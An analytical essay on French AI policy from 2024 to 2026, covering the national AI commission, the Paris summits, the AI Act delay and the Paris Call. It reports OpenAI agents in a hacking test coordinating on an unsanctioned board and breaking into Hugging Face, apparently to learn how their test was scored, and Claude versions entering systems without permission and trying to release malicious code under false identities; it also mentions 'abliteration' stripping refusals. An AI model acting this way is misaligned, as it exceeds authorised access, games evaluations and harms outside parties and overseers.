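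The commission largely dismissed the risk of deliberate misuse. It wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons any easier to produce than an online search would, citing a study by the research organisation RAND. That study tested the models of 2023, so it was weak support for a policy meant to last five years. The commission expected AI to give cybercriminals no permanent advantage, provided that defenders adopted it too. It also saw no significant extra risk in open models, partly because people can get around the safeguards on closed ones. But a company can fix a closed model or cut off abusive users, while it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

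Pouget made the commission's criticism of the American reporting rule for cloud providers sound stronger than it was. He wrote that the commission called the rule "an attempt" to slow foreign AI development and facilitate "economic espionage". The commission had written that the measures "risk slowing" development elsewhere, and that they reinforced American domination by hindering foreign capabilities and facilitating "economic intelligence". It described the measures' effects, but Pouget presented those effects as intended. The difference matters because this passage is the clearest support he gives for his broader claim that the French suspected others of using safety as a cover. The commission did object that computing thresholds are a poor measure of what a model can do, since a developer can split up a training run to stay below one.

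Pouget was right that concentration of power worried the commission more than rogue AI. The commission reported that three American companies had captured 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud infrastructure and applications, and that one American company held 80% of the market for designing AI chips. It also warned that money from technology giants could be a form of control, citing Microsoft's links with OpenAI. Mistral had announced a deal with Microsoft the month before, but the commission named only American startups in its warning.

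Pouget's summary is most misleading about jobs. He listed "labor disruptions" among the risks that the commission emphasised, but most of its chapter on jobs is reassuring. The commission estimated that AI could directly replace 5% of jobs, and expected the overall effect on French employment to be positive. It compared 321 French companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not, and found that employment grew faster among the adopters. It admitted that the adopters might have taken business, and therefore jobs, from their competitors. The data also predate ChatGPT. The commission did expect some occupations to shrink or disappear, and cited a study in which American freelancers lost work and income after ChatGPT came out.

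Pouget was close to the commission's text on languages and cultures, though his word "erasure" is stronger than its "weakening" of diversity. The commission noted that 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was in English. Its example was the first aeroplane flight, which ChatGPT credited to the Wright brothers but many French people credit to Clément Ader.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

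One argument that regulation burdens small companies more is that compliance has fixed costs. Mistral's five compliance staff made up 0.5% of its workforce in 2026, but would have been almost a quarter of the 22 employees it had in December 2023. In a survey of European generative AI startups that the commission reproduced, 24% named regulation as a main challenge, second only to financing at 51%.

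Mensch has gone further and accused American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (marketing by fear), franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* reported in June 2026. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation in order to stop others from catching up. *The Artificial Intelligence Value Chain*, a French Treasury paper (Chardon-Boucaud, Dozias and Gallezot, 2024), had made a similar complaint that some organisations use security concerns as a pretext for denying others access to their users' data.

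But the motives of the companies Mensch accused do not show whether the danger is real, and he has a motive too, since Mistral competes with them.

The first counterargument is that the rules put most of the burden on the largest companies. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a proposal for a national AI authority from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes the British and American approach as concentrating on a few models above a very high level of performance, without imposing governance measures in advance. The AI Act does impose duties, but it reserves the heaviest for models presumed to pose systemic risk. A startup that adapts someone else's model falls far below the threshold.

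American dominance also has older and larger causes. Chardon-Boucaud and colleagues reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 71% of France's cloud market in 2021, before any of these rules existed. Between 2013 and 2023, private investors put €289 billion into American AI companies, about 40 times the €7.2 billion they put into French ones, and removing every safety rule would not close that gap.

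The argument is strongest for a company like Mistral, which is small next to OpenAI but ambitious enough to cross the threshold. Even then, much depends on the type of rule. Testing and reporting add a modest cost to an expensive training run. A licensing system could let officials delay a challenger, and a ban on releasing powerful open models would remove the main way Mistral first won users. French suspicion of rules like licensing or such a ban is reasonable, but suspicion of the rules Europe adopted is much less so.

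### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and the French commission had named it as a company that built its strategy on open source. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

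A developer had lost control of its AI agents, which attacked and harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The French commission had listed "critical emergent behavior" in a chart of risks, but its discussion of cyberattacks was about criminals using AI as a tool. After July 2026, it is no longer reasonable to call loss of control hypothetical, at least on this scale.

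The attack is not evidence that AI is about to threaten humanity's survival, the specific claim the commission called hypothetical. The agents appear to have been trying to get information about a test, which is far from causing human extinction. The commission was also writing about the AI of early 2024 and was not wrong about those systems, but it budgeted too little for finding out when they would change.

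The incident also weakens the argument about incumbents. The agents belonged to one of the largest American developers, and a rule requiring companies to contain such systems during testing would first affect OpenAI and its closest rivals.

### Mistral's standing as a champion

Pouget's $2 billion valuation of Mistral was already out of date when he wrote. Club Choiseul Innovation (2024), a French business forum, reported that Mistral was valued at about €2 billion at the end of December 2023, but the company raised €600 million in June 2024 at a valuation of about €5.8 billion. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, led an investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A share sale the following month valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than 30 times as much.

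His claim that France ranked third for notable models was correct. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 counted 61 notable models from the United States in 2023, 15 from China and eight from France. The 2025 edition counted 40, 15 and three for 2024, so France kept its place with fewer than half as many models. The government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) called France an AI "championne" and cited its third place in a 2023 ranking. But Chardon-Boucaud and colleagues found that France ranked below tenth in the world for investment in AI startups relative to the size of its economy, behind Britain, Sweden and India.

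## Did France offer the alternative that Pouget called for?

France offered other countries much of the broader agenda that Pouget had suggested, but did less to show that it was not simply promoting its own companies. In the autumn of 2026, it began to lead international efforts on the frontier AI risks it had earlier played down.

### The Paris summit and its declaration

Like South Korea before it, France left "safety" out of the name of its event, the AI Action Summit. Macron hosted it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. The summit's declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), records participants from over 100 countries. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, 61 countries signed it, including China, India, Japan and Canada. That was more than twice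 as many as signed at Bletchley.

The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, avoid concentration in the AI market, prepare for changes in work and limit AI's environmental impact. DW (2025) quoted their call for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

The Paris declaration contains very little about frontier risks. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In Seoul, 16 companies, including Mistral, had promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but the declaration includes no check on whether they did. It also doesn't mention loss of control or the use of AI to build weapons.

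### A plan for other risks

Pouget had wanted France to offer its own plan for AI's risks instead of just rejecting the British and American one. The summit produced part of a plan. France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It is meant to pay for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as open datasets and tools. This was France's best attempt to show that openness can solve a problem other countries care about, since a public dataset in a neglected language helps anyone who wants to build a model for its speakers. On jobs, the signatories mostly agreed to study the problem through a network of national observatories.

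Ten days before the summit, France also set up an institute to test AI systems, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It coordinates work at four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not itself a new agency. With institutes from other countries, it has contributed to published tests of models' safeguards in languages other than English. Testing safeguards is a typically British method, but the concern with other languages is typically French. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps to run INESIA, so France was already treating AI partly as a security matter while presenting itself as the alternative to that approach. But INESIA's ambitions were modest. The French AI commission had suggested €15 million over five years for evaluation,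 whereas Britain had given its own institute's predecessor £100 million at the start.

Safety researchers and their allies sharply criticized the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, says Bletchley aimed to build scientific agreement on frontier risks, get companies to improve their safety plans, and prepare countries to cooperate on dangers that cross borders. It argues that France turned the series in another direction. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly complains that leaders talked about speeding up AI when the risks had grown along with the models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

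MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the same change. He saw the summit's lasting result as a chance to marginalise "the so-called existential risks of AI" for good. This goes well beyond Pouget, who advised France to widen the list of risks and stand by what it had already signed.

The critics were right that governments missed a chance to hold companies to their promises, but work on safety continued. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found progress in research presented at the summit's side events, and promising rules for frontier models in early drafts of the EU's code of practice. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford doubted that the change of mood would last, because the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022, and events in 2026 supported his view.

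### Two allies refuse to sign

Pouget had advised France to change the subject "without antagonizing allies". The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation", DW reported. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

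France can hardly take all the blame for the American refusal. Pouget was writing about the Biden administration, which had left office by then. A text focused on frontier risks would probably have pleased Vance even less. The British refusal is better evidence that France had neglected Pouget's advice, since Britain wanted more of what France had cut back. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

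France had more success with other countries. China and India supported it, as Pouget had expected, and so did allies such as Japan and Canada. But a coalition without the United States had little power over the companies that worried France, because most of them are American.

### Was it about the champions?

Pouget thought France also had to convince others that it was not just protecting its would-be champions. Macron made this harder when he told viewers, in a television interview just before the summit, to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, rather than ChatGPT.

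Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused Macron of turning the event into "a showcase for France's tech industry", with endless promotion of Mistral and other startups. Any host promotes its own companies, and the Bletchley summit partly promoted Britain. But France, unlike Britain, was also asking other countries to believe that its policy defended openness against dominant companies.

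The money also went mostly to industry. Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, mainly private money for data centres. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Current AI's starting budget was less than half a percent of the French figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because building data centres costs far more than publishing datasets, and the government could not have redirected most of the €109 billion.

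Some of the money came from abroad, which complicates the charge of protectionism. The United Arab Emirates promised between €30 billion and €50 billion, and the Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion. France was happy to let foreigners pay for computing power on French soil, much as the commission had recommended. This would make France less dependent on American data centres, but the new data centres would still use American chips.

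### Delaying the AI Act

At the summit Macron promised to simplify Europe's rules and bring them closer to those of the rest of the world. Mensch went further in July 2025, when he joined dozens of European business leaders in asking the EU to suspend the AI Act's main obligations for two years.

The French government asked for less. On 18 November 2025, at a meeting on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The next day, the Commission proposed postponing most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed on those later dates in May 2026.

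France's support for delaying the high-risk rules fits poorly with its 2023 argument for regulating uses. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and lending, so they were the part of the law that best matched France's position. The rules for general-purpose models, which France had opposed, stayed on schedule.

There was a practical case for the delay, because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late and a small company can hardly follow an unfinished standard. The delay is therefore weak evidence that France had stopped caring about harms at work, but it meant that job applicants would wait longer for protection from a risk that France had told the world to take more seriously.

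### Access as a security matter

Pouget had also wanted France to persuade other countries to resist securitisation rather than accept security-focused rules as "the price of access to the technology".

In June 2026 the United States used its control over Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to restrict who abroad could use the company's models. Pouget had not discussed the possibility that a government might withdraw access.

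This restriction supports the French case for independence better than Pouget's own example, a cloud-reporting rule that had not yet restricted anyone. It would not have affected people running open models on their own machines, though an open model is a substitute only if it is good enough for the job. But the restriction does not show that the security concerns were a pretext. If a model can break into well-defended networks, a government has a reason to be careful about who uses it, even if that also helps its own industry.

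France spent the autumn of 2026 asking governments to treat advanced AI as a threat to international security, and did not build a coalition against securitisation that year.

### From New Delhi to the Security Council

There was little sign of this early in the year. At the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, Macron defended Europe as a place that could both innovate and keep people safe. He promised to make protecting children a priority of France's G7 presidency that year. Pouget had recommended this approach, which addresses harms that worry voters everywhere.

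The change came on 23 September, when the UN Security Council met at France's request to discuss what AI means for international peace and security. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). France held the Council's presidency that month, and Barrot invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), industry leaders warned the Council about the risks.

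Barrot gave two reasons for calling the meeting. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test, though METR had understood their motive differently. The second was a series of incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot wrote that models acting outside their designers' limits were "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat), and that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every case.

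Barrot's remarks are hard to reconcile with the reassuring tone of the commission's 2024 report. He described loss of control, one of the two main dangers on the Bletchley agenda, as something that had already happened, though he did not predict human extinction. He also pointed out that both companies had promised to make their models more secure, which is a criticism of the voluntary commitments that France had so far been content with.

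National interest may have played a part, since Barrot described Hugging Face as a Franco-American company. France had feared that American companies would dominate the market, and now an American company's agents had attacked a platform that had French founders and was central to open AI. France's concern about frontier risks no longer conflicted with its suspicion of American companies.

French companies were also calling for rules. Thales, a defence and electronics group whose largest shareholder is the French state, did so in September. Its call is evidence of opinion in French industry, but not of the government's view.

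On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed. This suggests that France preferred to lead its own initiative, though one unsigned text is weak evidence of a government's policy, especially when that government was about to chair a meeting on the subject.

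### The Paris Call

That initiative came on 9 November, when Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration about frontier models published by the French president's office. It credits earlier work in several forums, including a G7 meeting on AI in Evian under France's presidency.

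The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Dutch government, covers the dangers that the Paris summit left out. The signatories agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results where these are not sensitive, and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, while developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use".

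Mistral signed, although that last promise conflicts with the argument it and France had made in 2023 for regulating uses instead of models. A model still in training has no users or application, so a duty to be able to stop it can only apply to the model itself.

The Paris Call also treated open models more cautiously than the commission, which had seen no significant extra risk in them. Developers who signed it acknowledged the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which means altering its parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They wanted to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open models for research and innovation, but the text does not explain how to do both.

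*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed at first. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and the Dutch list has nine states, including Japan and Britain.

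Britain's signature matters for Pouget's advice about allies, because Britain had refused to sign in Paris the year before. But the coalition had only nine states, compared with 61 in February 2025. The new declaration placed more demands on frontier developers than the Paris one, which had placed few, and France won far less support for it.

France had clearly changed its position on how serious frontier risks are. According to Stanciuc, Macron now spoke of "real risks to our collective security", which is the language of securitisation. It is less clear that France had changed its mind about binding rules. Like the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had proposed in 2023, the Paris Call has no penalties, but it does commit signatories to independent evaluation and to standards overseen by national authorities, which the 2023 proposal did not. France also did not adopt the kind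 of security policy that Pouget had described it as opposing. The Paris Call asks developers to accept scrutiny and does not restrict which countries may use or build powerful models.

### Flattery, children and jobs

The day after the Paris Call, a commission of experts gave Macron a report on a different set of harms. Xinhua's *French experts recommend tighter regulation of generative AI* (2026) summarised its 18 recommendations, which mainly concern AI's effects on people's thinking, mental health and relationships, and on public debate. The experts wanted strict rules on chatbots that flatter their users or pretend to be human, so that companies cannot exploit psychological weaknesses for profit. They also wanted schools to teach children about AI from an early age, and the government to have a plan for responding quickly to disinformation. The Élysée's copy of the report lists psychiatrists,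 a neuropsychologist and law professors among the commission's members, whereas the 2024 commission had seats for Mistral and Meta.

Their report fits the older French preference for regulating what companies do with AI, and it extends the list of everyday harms that Pouget had encouraged France to emphasise. It is not evidence of a change on frontier risks. But the experts also recommended that no consumer product based on generative AI should reach the market until specialists from several fields have assessed its risks, which is stricter than anything France had fought in Brussels. The AI Act has no such general requirement for chatbots, and Mistral's chatbot would have to meet this one too. These are recommendations to the president, not government policy.

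The Élysée also published a charter that day on making AI safer for children, *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). France kept its industrial policy after turning towards safety. On 3 December, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that Macron had called for more public and private money for AI and warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models.

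Macron cannot stand again in the 2027 presidential election. According to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026), the candidates to succeed him broadly agree that France must prepare for the economic and social upheaval caused by AI, but disagree about how to achieve technological sovereignty and what part Europe should play in it.
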